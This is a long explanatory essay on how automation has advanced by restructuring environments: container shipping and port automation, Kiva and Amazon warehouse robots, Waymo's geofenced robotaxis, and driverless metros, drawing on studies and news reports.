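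For trade among 22 industrialized countries, the β₁ effects over three five-year periods added up to 2.595. The equation uses logarithms, so this means trade was multiplied by e^2.595, or about 13.4, an increase of 1,240% over 15 years. The same method gave an increase of 68% for a free-trade agreement. The estimate of β₂ was far smaller, at 0.161, which is 17.4% more trade in suitable products within five years, with no significant difference in growth after that.

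The larger figure is weak evidence of what containers caused. Countries chose when to adopt them, and those that expected their trade to grow had the most reason to build container ports. Bernhofen and colleagues checked whether adopters' trade was already growing faster before adoption. In their main analysis, it was not growing faster among the industrialized countries, but some of their other versions did not support that result. In the sample of all countries, adopters' trade was already on a different path. The figure's size also calls for caution, because world trade as a whole grew only about sevenfold between the early 1960s and 1990. The figure is an average over separate product flows, half of them worth less than $78,000, so it does not mean that containers multiplied the total value of these countries' trade by 13.

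The 17.4% estimate is easier to believe. Another cause could explain it only by favoring products that fit in containers over those that don't, just when a pair of countries adopted containers, and the check found no such difference beforehand. But the estimate measures only the gap between the two groups of products, so it misses any benefit they shared, such as better railways and less crowded ports. The full effect is probably larger than 17.4% and much smaller than 1,240%.

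### Automated terminals

Shipping containers have the same corners everywhere, which should make them easy for robots to handle. Notteboom, Pallis and Rodrigue, who study port economics, describe the container as the standard unit at the center of terminal automation. Since 1993, operators have introduced driverless vehicles that carry containers across the terminal and cranes that stack them without a driver on board. They have automated the quay cranes least. In *The paradoxes of port productivity*, an anonymous executive told the trade publication The Loadstar that driving a ship-to-shore crane takes great skill, while driving a tractor between the quay and the stacks is an unpleasant job and much easier to automate. The yard is also flat, closed off and controlled by its operator, whereas quay cranes have to work with ships that arrive from outside and move with the water.

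Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) summarizes a 2021 review of port automation by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD. Operators had only partly automated 53 terminals, which made up about 4% of world capacity. These terminals were generally no more productive than conventional ones, and a port's size, location and organization affected its performance more than automation did. Automation cut labor costs but raised capital costs, so whether it saved money depended largely on local wages.

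*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found a similar mixture. GAO interviewed 34 port authorities, terminal operators and other organizations. Two terminal operators, one American and one foreign, said that after several years their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment, which they had not expected. A few interviewees said that fog or rain could block the view of a crane's cameras when a driver in the cab might still see, and that automated machines could not handle events they weren't programmed for. A few also said that connecting more equipment to the internet can make a terminal more vulnerable to cyberattacks. One American operator, however, spent ten years rebuilding its terminal and reported that it had doubled its capacity and become the most productive in the country. It also had more breakdowns than before, and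 higher labor costs, partly because it was handling more cargo.

GAO did not find enough published studies and performance data to draw broad conclusions. Much of the other evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. APM Research Lab reports that a study for West Coast employers found faster processing at automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, while a union-funded study attributed the rise in cargo there to larger sites and cargo diverted from other terminals. CENIT, a transport research center, found that recent research and industry data point to lower productivity but expected better technology to change this, according to ECTRI's *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals*. PortNews' *Automation?* describes a CENIT study, commissioned by two international dockworkers' organizations, that reached a similar verdict on full automation. King (2019) reported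 on an earlier McKinsey survey in which automation also lowered productivity, by 7 to 15%, while lowering operating costs by 15 to 35%.

Automation is nevertheless spreading. The International Transport Workers' Federation (2025), a union body, estimated that about 7% of container ports are highly automated and that the share is rising. Operators have reasons other than speed to automate. Automated cranes can pack containers more densely where land is short, and several people told GAO that keeping workers away from heavy machinery reduces injuries.

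The Forum attributed the weak results to automated terminals being expensive to build and hard to adjust. They suit ports with a steady flow of cargo, but very large ships bring thousands of containers at once and then leave the equipment idle. A port that hires from a pool of workers can match its staff to the traffic. A few ports and operators told GAO that automated handling equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it would be near the end of its working life. This evidence mostly concerns equipment that follows programmed rules, so it is weak evidence of how well a terminal would run if its machines could handle exceptions as people do.

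### The work left over

Containers moved the job of handling loose goods away from the ship, to the factories and warehouses where people pack and unpack them. Dockworkers noticed this early, and in 1960 arbitrators in New York ordered employers to pay up to a dollar a ton on containers that workers outside the union had packed or unpacked away from the pier. Some goods, including heavy machinery and some steel products, never went into containers.

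Robots have begun to do some of the unpacking. Boston Dynamics sells a robot called Stretch that unloads cartons from trailers and containers. It has a wheeled base, cameras to locate the cartons, and a single arm with a suction gripper. Stretch needs far better perception than a dock crane, because no standard specifies where each carton sits, and cartons can slide during the journey. It still benefits from a simpler standard object, the flat-sided cardboard box, and loose tires or furniture are harder for a robot to unload.

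Lashing is another job that remains. A large ship carries containers up to eleven high on deck, and dockworkers do much of the lashing and twist-lock handling by hand, with heavy metal rods, in the narrow gaps between stacks. Identec Solutions, which sells terminal technology, lists both tasks separately from operating the crane. Below deck, cell guides have made most of this work unnecessary.

The container made inspection harder. A crane can lift a container whatever is inside, but a customs officer has to know the contents. The officer has a list of what was declared, but neither the port nor the shipping line can vouch for it. Opening the doors usually reveals only a wall of cartons. Levinson estimates that a port such as Busan or Rotterdam handles perhaps 40,000 loaded containers on an average working day, far too many to search. The uniform exterior makes a container of drugs or weapons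 as easy to move as a container of shoes. Finding the few dangerous containers takes judgment about shippers, routes and paperwork, and better machine intelligence could be worth more for that work than for operating cranes.

### Who can block a redesign

The container threatened dockworkers' jobs, and their unions could close the ports. On the East Coast, employers and the union eventually agreed on a payment, set in 1960 at a dollar a ton. That was less than a fifth of what McLean had saved per ton on loading the *Ideal-X*, so employers could compensate the union and still come out well ahead. The payments grew into "container royalties", which employers still pay and which fund extra wages and health care for dockworkers.

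Automation has reopened the argument. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association struck for three days at ports from Maine to Texas. According to gCaptain's *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos*, automation remained unresolved until January 2025, after which nearly 99% of voting members approved a contract that runs until September 30, 2030. The contract bars employers from building fully automated terminals, using fully automated container-handling equipment (defined as "devoid of human interaction"), or operating ship-to-shore cranes remotely.

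For most other technology, the union can bargain over its introduction but cannot veto it. An employer that wants to introduce new equipment must notify the union and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If that fails, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. Employers may run new yard cranes by remote control, but they need at least one operator per crane while serving ships and trucks at the same time. A terminal that breaks the technology rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labor. These terms still allow more machines. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it already has.

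West Coast dockworkers have a different union and contract. The Pacific Maritime Association (2025), which represents employers there, quotes clauses that forbid the union to interfere with labor-saving devices and that recognize the introduction of robotic equipment. Even with that freedom, operators had automated only three of the 12 terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach by 2023, according to the UCLA Labor Center (2023). The need for union consent is therefore only one obstacle to automation, along with doubtful returns.

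The East Coast contract bans machines that operate without a person taking part, however they work, so a general-purpose robot in the cab of an old crane would break it just as a purpose-built automatic crane would. Where no such contract applies, the robot's owner could use it in one terminal without asking anyone else to change their equipment. By contrast, McLean's container could not spread until shipping lines, railroads, ports and governments in many countries had agreed on where its corners would be.

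## Warehouses rebuilt around mobile robots

A warehouse owner can rebuild the whole floor without asking any other company to change its equipment. Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company, used this freedom to design warehouses around small mobile robots and installed the first permanent system in 2006. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes how the system worked. Mountz had founded Kiva, and Wurman and D'Andrea were professors who also worked for it.

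### Filling an order before Kiva

In a large online bookseller's warehouse of the time, an order for two books could take four people. Two pickers in different zones each collected a batch of books for many customers. The books traveled by conveyor to a sorting machine, where a third worker laid them one at a time on moving trays, barcode up. The machine scanned each book and tipped it down a chute to a fourth worker, who sorted the books into separate orders and packed them. Picking in batches reduced walking, but the warehouse had to pay for machinery to separate the batches into orders.

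Conveyors and sorters also restructure the environment, moving goods across a building without any machine that can steer. But Wurman and colleagues wrote that such systems usually cost tens of millions of dollars, and that a large warehouse took 12 to 24 months to bring into operation. Owners could not easily move or extend the equipment, so they bought enough for several years of growth and ran it below capacity. The online grocer Webvan, where Mountz had worked, spent several hundred million dollars on a few highly automated warehouses and never cut its costs enough to make money on its orders.

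### Bringing the shelves to the worker

Kiva kept the worker in one place and moved the shelves. It stored products on pods, free-standing shelving units about three feet square, arranged in blocks on a gridded floor. Workers stood at stations around the edge. To deliver a product, a low robot drove under the right pod, lifted it about two inches off the floor and carried it to a station. There it waited in a short queue, then rotated the pod so the correct side faced the worker. Lights and a laser pointer showed the worker which bin to pick from and which carton to fill. The robot then parked the pod in any free space. Other workers refilled the pods at similar stations.

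A customer's warehouse might stock 100,000 or more kinds of product, but the robot handled only pods. Like a container crane, it didn't need information about what it was carrying.

Wurman and colleagues contrasted the warehouse with search and rescue and land-mine detection, where the surroundings are so difficult that affordable robots were still a long way off. They credited the Kiva robots' "controlled, known environment" with "greatly simplifying the design problem and making the solution practical".

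### How the robots find their way

*Optimization and Coordinated Autonomy in Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (Enright and Wurman, 2011) describes two ways each Kiva robot tracks its position. The first is dead reckoning, which means estimating a position from the distance and direction traveled since the last known one. Its errors add up, so a robot that misjudges distance by 1% is off by a meter after traveling a hundred. The second is detecting markers that Kiva placed on the floor. Each time a robot sees a marker with its camera, it can correct its estimate, so it never has to work out where it is from the appearance of the room. Amazon, which bought Kiva in 2012, puts two-dimensional barcodes on the floors where its robots drive.

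The grid also gives the robot a ready-made version of Kirsh's graph, in which each cell is a state and each move to a neighboring cell is an action. Kiva's robots searched this graph with A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. For each cell n that it reaches, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the path so far and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. On a grid, h(n) can simply be the number of rows plus the number of columns left to cross. A* always extends the path with the lowest f, so it wastes little time on cells that lead away from the destination. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, the route it finds is the cheapest one. Wurman and colleagues described many of their methods as textbook versions of well-known algorithms, which would not have been enough on a battlefield or in a collapsed building.

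The robots had sensors to detect obstacles, but staff dealt with larger disturbances by changing the system's map. When an electrician needed to drive a cherry picker onto one customer's floor to reach the rafters, staff marked a large area as closed. The robots planned routes around it, and the workers kept filling orders. A person had to anticipate the problem and enter the closure in the software.

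### Who decides which robot goes where

A central program, the job manager, assigned each order to a station and chose the pods and robots to serve it. The station's software then sent each robot a request to fetch its pod and show a particular side. The robot looked up where the pod was and planned the trip. It received no information about which items the worker would take.

The job manager had to keep the workers busy with as few robots as possible. The number of robots a warehouse needs is roughly

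robots ≈ (lines picked per hour × hours per trip) ÷ lines picked per trip,

where a line is one product on an order, in whatever quantity the customer wants. If workers take two lines from each pod that arrives instead of one, the warehouse needs about half as many robots. The job manager therefore tried to give each station orders that had products in common.

Travel distance also depends on where the robots park each pod. In Enright and Wurman's example, a popular pod moves every 15 minutes and an unpopular one every two hours. Over two hours, parking the popular pod close to the stations shortens eight trips, whereas parking the unpopular one there shortens only one.

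Finding the best combination of all these choices was impractical because orders arrived throughout the day, robots got in each other's way, and workers took an unpredictable amount of time. Kiva's software instead made each decision as it came up, using rules that estimated what each option would cost the warehouse owner. Enright and Wurman compared the robots to taxis in a city and wrote that the real complexity lay in the control software. Restructuring the floor had therefore moved some of the difficulty from the individual robot to a central program. That program was good at allocating pods, robots and stations but could do nothing else, so, like the robots, it was not a general-purpose agent.

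### What Kiva reported

All the performance figures come from people who worked for Kiva. They reported that output per worker typically at least doubled. With a queue of pods at the station, a new side of a pod faced the worker every six seconds, which gives 600 lines an hour. Wurman and colleagues put the claimed peaks of the best competing systems at 200 to 400 lines an hour. Kiva had sustained 600 in its own test facility, with workers taking a single item at a time. In its business cases, the company usually projected that a system would pay for itself in one to three years.

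Results from customers' warehouses were less clear-cut. In a three-month trial at a candy warehouse, the picker filled five to six times as many orders as before, but the old method was driving around on a forklift. The office supply company Staples provides a more demanding comparison, because Kiva's robots worked in the same Pennsylvania building as a conveyor system. Workers using the robots filled orders at more than twice the rate of those using the conveyors. Staples began with 30 robots and soon had more than 150. By 2011, one Kiva customer had 1,000.

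Wurman and colleagues also worked through a hypothetical bookseller that ships 100,000 boxes a day with two lines in each. Filling in the steps of their calculation gives these figures:

| | Conveyors and sorters | Kiva |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on duty at a time | 75 | 25 |
| Hours of work a day, over two shifts | 1,200 | 400 |
| Lines per hour of work | 167 | 500 |
| Wages a day, at $10 an hour | $12,000 | $4,000 |

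The bookseller saves $8,000 a day, or $2 million over 250 working days, and needs about 200 robots. To pay for itself in one to three years, the system would have to cost between $2 million and $6 million.

The example assumes that output per worker triples, which is more than Kiva reported for Staples. If it only doubled, the bookseller would need 600 hours of work a day and would save $1.5 million a year. Overestimating output per worker therefore changes the result fairly little. The result depends more on the starting figure of 75 workers, which Wurman and colleagues qualified with "perhaps". It also leaves out the cost of maintaining the robots.

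### Why people still did the picking

Kiva's robots replaced workers' walking, but people still had to take products off the shelves because Kiva had standardized the pods and not their contents. A port can move a container without opening it, but a warehouse that sells single items has to handle them individually. Someone has to find one toothbrush among others in a bin, grip it without crushing the package, and put it in a carton next to a book and a bottle of shampoo.

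Machines could already do more of this when products were all alike. Wurman and colleagues noted that automated storage systems worked very fast with uniform goods such as CDs. A general retailer cannot require everything it sells to be the same shape. It could ask suppliers to pack products in a few standard boxes, but the boxes would take up more space and someone would have to fill them.

The robots also reduced the labor cost of each line picked. At $10 an hour, the bookseller's wages come to about six cents a line with conveyors and two cents with Kiva. A robotic hand that replaced the picker would save at most two cents a line, and it would have to be quick, since a worker might spend as little as four seconds with a pod. The labor cost of crane driving fell in the same way in container ports, although picking remained a much larger share of warehouse work than crane driving was of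 port work.

### Searching for better floor plans

Kiva used a detailed simulation to plan customers' installations, and tested designs with as many as 1,500 robots and 20,000 pods. Researchers have since automated part of this design work. In *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) used existing algorithms to steer the robots and changed the position of the shelves. They noted that most other attempts to increase the throughput of such warehouses improve the algorithm instead.

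One method for designing warehouse layouts starts with a grid on which each cell is a shelf, a workstation or open floor. A search program proposes a layout, and a second program repairs it so that robots can reach every shelf. A simulator then counts how many deliveries robots complete in that layout. Because simulation is slow, the search also trains a model to predict the result and uses it to choose which layouts to simulate. Layouts designed by people, with shelves in regular blocks, became congested as the number of robots rose. The optimized layouts had less congestion and higher throughput, and in some cases they could handle twice as many robots.

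These tests involved a few hundred robots at most, and the number of possible layouts grows exponentially with the size of the floor. In *Arbitrarily Scalable Environment Generators via Neural Cellular Automata* (2023), the same group searched for a rule that generates layouts rather than a single layout. The rule fills in each cell by looking at its neighbors, so the researchers could develop it on a small floor and apply it to a much larger one. They simulated up to 2,350 robots on layouts generated this way.

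Operators can also change a warehouse's traffic rules without moving its shelves. *Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), assigns a weight to each move between neighboring cells and searches for the weights that give the highest throughput. A high weight in one direction discourages robots from using a lane that way, making it nearly a one-way street. Kiva's designers could already set such weights by hand.

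All this evidence comes from simulation, and the searches mainly optimize throughput rather than other needs, such as firefighters' access to the middle of the floor. Still, the experiments show that a better floor plan can substitute for better coordination among robots, just as the grid substituted for better perception.

### Robots that leave the grid

Companies have used automated guided vehicles in warehouses since the 1950s, mostly for heavy loads such as rolls of paper and engine blocks. Traditional ones follow a fixed guide, such as a wire under the floor, and stop if something blocks the way. Kiva's robots could choose among many routes, but only on a floor covered with markers. Freely navigating robots need fewer changes to the building because they use their own sensors to locate themselves and steer around people.

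Amazon has added free-moving robots but still uses robots that follow a grid. BTW Media says Hercules, a successor to Kiva's robot, follows a structured grid and brings pods to a worker, much as Kiva's did. Stroh (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse*, found Hercules robots in use at a fulfillment center in Kent in August 2026.

Proteus, Amazon's free-moving robot, can carry carts weighing nearly 400 kilograms and works among people. In June 2026, Amazon was using it in 25 US fulfillment centers, but only in the dock areas. A loading dock is hard to turn into a closed grid because workers and goods keep crossing it. Proteus still benefits from some restructuring, since someone has already put the goods on a cart and the robot doesn't have to climb stairs or open packages.

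That month Amazon unveiled a new version of Proteus that can work anywhere in a building where goods need moving and that takes instructions in ordinary language. Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics division, said that an employee tells the robot what needs doing, and "it figures out the priority, the route, the timing". The robot was still in Amazon's laboratories. Davey also reported in *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12 billion Europe push* that Amazon planned to introduce it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

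The change in how people instruct Proteus may matter as much as the change in where it can go. Kiva's programs exchanged well over 100 types of message, each with a fixed meaning, such as a request for a particular side of a particular pod. If a worker asks Proteus to clear the carts by the door before the next truck arrives, it has to infer which carts and which truck the worker means, and where to put the carts. Its designers can't test every sentence a worker might use in advance. But the new Proteus still only moves goods, so it is a more capable narrow system and some way from a general-purpose agent.

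### Machines that pick

Amazon is also trying to automate the work that Kiva left to people. Its robot Vulcan combines cameras with a sense of touch, so it can reach into a densely packed space and feel what it is pushing against. Amazon developed Vulcan for a facility in Spokane, Washington, and has since started using it for more complex picking in Hamburg, with more European sites to follow. Vulcan deals directly with the variety inside the bin, which Kiva avoided.

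Standard objects still make an arm's job easier. Another Amazon system, STARK, lifts full totes (reusable storage bins) off a conveyor and places them on carts. It can grip every tote the same way, whatever is inside. After a first trial in Barcelona, Amazon plans to have STARK at 15 European sites by 2027.

Blue Jay was a more ambitious project that lasted only a few months. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), published on Amazon's website in October 2025, described it as a system that coordinates several robotic arms. The arms picked, stowed and consolidated items at the same time, which Amazon said turned three assembly lines into one (Daily Sabah, *Amazon earnings beat estimates on surging cloud growth*). Amazon was testing the system in South Carolina. On February 25, 2026, Amazon added a note to its announcement saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in operations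 but would keep the underlying technology.

Amazon designed Blue Jay for a type of same-day warehouse in which the automation forms a single, massive, tightly integrated structure, leaving little room to reconfigure the hardware, according to people familiar with the project quoted in TechSpot's *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut*. If they are right, Blue Jay had a problem that Wurman and colleagues had found in conveyors and sorters in 2008. A highly restructured environment can be hard to restructure again, and a machine built to fit it may not be usable elsewhere. Amazon said only that it was always experimenting, and it has published too little about Blue Jay's performance to rule out that the arms were also too slow or unreliable.

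### A plan for automated delivery stations

Amazon has not settled on more capable robots as the solution everywhere. Its delivery stations, the last stop for packages before they reach the customer, are still mostly manual. Workers sort parcels by hand, load them into bags and set them out for drivers. In August 2026, Business Insider reported on an internal planning document for Project Tetromino, Amazon's project for "fully automated" stations. Bishop (2026) summarized the report for the technology news site GeekWire in *Amazon eyes 'fully automated' delivery stations*.

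According to Business Insider, a key part of the technology could come from Boxbot, a California company whose system sorts packages into loading order using conveyors and storage trays. Boxbot says this is up to ten times faster than sorting by hand. The approach resembles Kiva's more than Vulcan's. Once a parcel is on a known tray, software can release it at the right moment, and no robot has to search for it in a pile.

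According to PYMNTS's *The Hardest Job in Logistics Is Going to Robots*, the planning document projected that the new stations would process packages at about 2.5 times the rate of the existing design. Amazon disputed the report. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the details were "inaccurate and don't reflect our current plans" and called the project one of many early ideas the company evaluates. The 2.5 figure is therefore a reported projection for a system Amazon may never build. Only the station would be fully automated, since a driver would still carry the packages to people's doors.

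### Robots and staff

Amazon had more than a million robots in its fulfillment network in August 2026, according to GeekWire, and planned to more than double its number of robotic arms that year. The total includes machines with very different abilities, from grid-bound Hercules robots to Vulcan, so we can't tell from an increase in the count whether Amazon is relying more on restructured floors or on more capable machines.

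Amazon also had 1.578 million full-time and part-time employees in the third quarter of 2025, not counting contractors and temporary staff, EcommerceBytes reported. About 1.2 million people worked in its warehouses, according to a 2025 estimate in GeekWire. In the year to the third quarter, the number of employees rose 1.7% while the number of items sold rose 11%, so Amazon sold about 9% more items per employee. This is only a rough guide to what robots contributed, because the headcount includes office staff and leaves out many delivery drivers.

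GeekWire, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the number of packages Amazon shipped per employee each year rose from 175 to nearly 3,870 in a decade. This increase is hard to attribute to robots alone, because over the same period Amazon took over much of the delivery work it had previously given to carriers such as UPS. Packages once counted as another company's shipments became Amazon's own, which raises the figure even if nobody in a warehouse works any faster. The Journal also reported an average of about 670 employees per facility, the lowest in at least 16 years. That decline is also hard to attribute to robots alone, since Amazon has opened many smaller buildings.

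Internal documents seen by the New York Times suggest that Amazon expects much larger effects. According to Fortune's (2025) summary, the company aimed to automate 75% of its operations, and robots would let it avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item. Amazon objected to the Times's account, Fortune reported a day later. The 160,000 figure counts hires Amazon would avoid, so its total workforce could still grow if sales grew fast enough. In Europe, Amazon plans to add 25,000 fulfillment center workers over the next few years while it brings in the new robots.

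Amazon's most automated buildings still rely on people for much of the picking. In Shreveport, Louisiana, thousands of mobile robots and a set of robotic arms bring items to employees at workstations, Amazon says. The building needs 30% more reliability, maintenance and engineering staff, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*.

People also handle the seasonal peak in work. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* that Amazon said it would hire 300,000 temporary workers in the United States for the 2026 holidays, up from 250,000 the year before. Extra robots bought for December would stand idle for much of the following year, as automated port equipment does between large ships.

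## Driving confined to mapped areas

A taxi company can choose which streets its driverless cars use and in what conditions, and it can study those streets in advance. It does not own them, so it cannot lay a grid of markers across them or keep pedestrians off them. Waymo, the Alphabet company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States.

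### Design domains and levels of automation

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers of an automated vehicle intend it to work. It can specify the area, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. The geofence is the geographical part of it. SAE International, an engineers' association, uses the term in its standard J3016, which defines six levels of driving automation:

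| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or acts for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives within its domain | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives within its domain and reaches a safe stop unaided if something goes wrong | Nothing |
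| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver could | Nothing |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the domain. A shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace in dry weather and a taxi that crosses San Francisco at night in the rain are both at Level 4. The level therefore records who is responsible for the driving, not how capable the machine is or how much people have simplified its surroundings.

A small mapped area is easier to cover safely, but it excludes trips. If a service reaches a fraction p of the places that people in a city travel between, and starting points and destinations are independent, it can offer p² of all trips. Raising coverage from 50% to 60% of places would therefore raise the share of possible trips from 25% to 36%. A well-placed boundary allows more trips than this, because many trips are short and cluster in busy districts. Waymo argues that it deploys where demand is high,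 according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026). People still have to drive the trips that cross the boundary.

### What Waymo prepares in advance

Waymo makes a high-definition, three-dimensional map of each area, recording fixed features such as lanes, curbs, signs and traffic lights. The car works out where it is by comparing what its sensors detect with the map. Because the map already supplies the fixed features, the car's computer can devote more processing to whatever is moving or new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also credits maps with a "jump-start" to validation, the work of establishing that the car is safe enough to carry passengers from the first trip.

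Waymo also needs local depots where staff charge, clean and repair the cars, and it tests them in each city before the public can ride. Remote staff help when a car's software cannot determine how to proceed. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's safety chief, has said that these workers, some of them in the Philippines, provide guidance and do not drive the cars.

Waymo's cars in California needed this help about once every 206 miles in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo recorded 161,824 remote-assistance stops there, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, while its cars drove 33.3 million miles. That is rare enough for a small staff to support many cars, unless the requests all arrive at once, as they did during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

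### What the car still has to handle

These preparations give the company and the car information about the streets but leave the streets almost unchanged. Pedestrians still cross between junctions, delivery vans double-park, and other drivers run red lights. A geofence mostly selects an environment, which is Kirsh's option of moving somewhere else. It does not simplify the streets inside it the way Kiva's marked floor simplified a warehouse.

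Waymo's cars therefore carry a lot of equipment. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, records the shapes of surrounding objects. Cameras read signs and the colors of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works in heavy rain or fog. Large learned models use this data to plan a path. A separate AI-based system then checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that violates them or risks a collision.

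Rarer situations need something closer to general understanding. When a police officer directs traffic by hand at the scene of a crash, the car has to interpret the gestures in context. For such cases, Waymo uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Waymo trained it with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Waymo's model is too slow and too poor at spatial reasoning to control the car, so it supplies hints to the faster system that drives.

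### Closing the track

Driverless metros show what a fully enclosed environment can do. Lille, in northern France, opened one in 1983, long before machine learning could recognize a pedestrian. Tunnels, fences and viaducts keep people and vehicles off the tracks, and many driverless lines have doors along the platform edge that open only when a train has stopped behind them. A control system follows every train and gives each one a point that it must not pass. The computer on the train has to keep

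v² ÷ 2a < distance to that point,

where v is the train's speed and a is the rate at which its brakes slow it. At 20 meters per second, with braking of 1 meter per second squared, the train needs 200 meters of clear track. It does not have to recognize anything on the way.

An operator can even convert an old line to run without drivers. Paris opened Line 1 of its Métro in 1900 and had made it driverless by the end of 2012, after installing platform doors and new train controls.

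The same formula gives a car braking hard from 30 miles an hour on a dry road a stopping distance of about 13 meters, not counting reaction time. Nobody can guarantee that those 13 meters will stay clear. If a child steps out from behind a parked van 8 meters ahead, the car can avoid a collision only if it has already slowed down or has room to swerve. The car therefore has to anticipate people it cannot see, which the metro does not have to do because its builders kept people off the track.

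A city can help self-driving cars without fencing off the road by installing roadside sensors. Cameras, radar and lidar mounted on poles track the traffic at a junction, and a camera on a tall pole can see a child hidden from a car by a van. A nearby computer works out where each vehicle and pedestrian is, and a radio transmitter sends their positions to passing cars, along with the state of the traffic lights.

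China has made this an aim of national policy. In July 2024, five government departments chose 20 cities and groups of cities to pilot "vehicle-road-cloud integration". In 2021, the Chinese technology company Baidu had announced a test in which cars drove on public roads using only roadside sensors. If that worked reliably, cars could be much simpler.

Commercial robotaxis in China, including Baidu's, nevertheless carry their own full set of sensors, so roadside sensing has so far added to the car's abilities without replacing them. A car that depended on the poles could drive only where a city had installed them, and it couldn't detect its surroundings if a unit broke. Roadside sensing also has the same coordination problem as the container, because a city gains little from equipping junctions until cars can use the signals, and carmakers gain little from adding receivers until many junctions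 send them.

### Are the tracks still there?

Autor wrote in 2014 that the Google car was "more akin to a train running on invisible tracks" than to a human driver. By his account, it could not drive on an unfamiliar road. It steered mainly by comparing sensor readings with maps that people had corrected by hand, although it could brake or turn to avoid an obstacle. When the road differed from the map in an important way, because of a detour or a police officer directing traffic in place of a light, the car signaled to the person on board to take over.

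Much of this no longer holds. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so no one on board can take over. The company describes the map as one input alongside the sensors and updates it with AI. It also says its software now handles detours and police hand signals, Autor's two examples of situations that would defeat the car.

One part of the description still fits, since Waymo offers no rides outside its service areas. Differences between the expected road and the real one also still cause trouble. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began to return to them in late July. Autor's car was supposed to detect such a difference and request help, so driving into the closed sections was a worse failure, although the incidents alone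 do not establish whether the maps or the driving software was at fault. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the cars kept meeting situations for which they had no scripted response.

The pause also shows an advantage of a defined domain, since Waymo could withdraw its whole fleet from one type of road and keep running on the others. The pause probably reduced ridership. Hubbard calculated that weekly rides in California averaged about 288,000 in July and August, 9% below June, though he could not establish that the pause was the reason. Rides recovered to about 357,000 a week in September, and that month's total of 1,528,823 driverless rides was the highest Waymo had recorded in the state, 50% more than a year earlier.

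### How much work a new city takes

Waymo carried passengers in six metropolitan areas when it announced four more in February 2026, according to AJC's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major US markets* (2026). By September 1 it served 14. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, relays Bloomberg's figures for each area. The last column here divides cars by area, and since many of the figures are minimums, it is approximate:

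| Area | Cars | Square miles | Cars per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 330 | 3.6 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 | 7.5 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 | 1.4 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 | 1 |

The 14 service areas together covered about 1,600 square miles, roughly the size of Rhode Island. In late October, Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, increasing the total by about 16% (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). San Diego's area grew by 80%, according to The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026).

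Waymo opens its service in each city in stages. In San Diego and Tampa, it started driverless rides for employees on July 8, Quartz (2026) reported. It admitted the first members of the public on September 1 and opened the service to everyone six weeks later, on October 14. In Dallas, going from the first public riders to a service open to everyone took about five months, from February to August 4, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

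The later cities moved faster, but these dates leave out the mapping and supervised driving that came first. Waymo announced Tampa in November 2025, more than nine months before the first public rides there. The pace also varied by city, as Las Vegas began the employee stage on the same day as San Diego and Tampa but was not among the cities that opened in September.

In August 2026, California regulators finished approving a much larger territory for Waymo, which takes in the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo said it would expand into this territory gradually. The service was therefore limited by something other than permission, perhaps partly by the number of cars. If Waymo spread the same fleet over twice the area, passengers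 would wait longer, so the size of a geofence reflects business decisions as well as what the car can do.

### The crash record

Kusano and colleagues (2024) compared human drivers' crash rates with Waymo's rate over 7.1 million miles driven without anyone behind the wheel. They counted Waymo's crashes using the reports that US regulators require from operators of automated vehicles. They corrected for types of vehicle and road, and for underreporting, because police records miss many minor crashes. Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower than the human rate, and its rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower.

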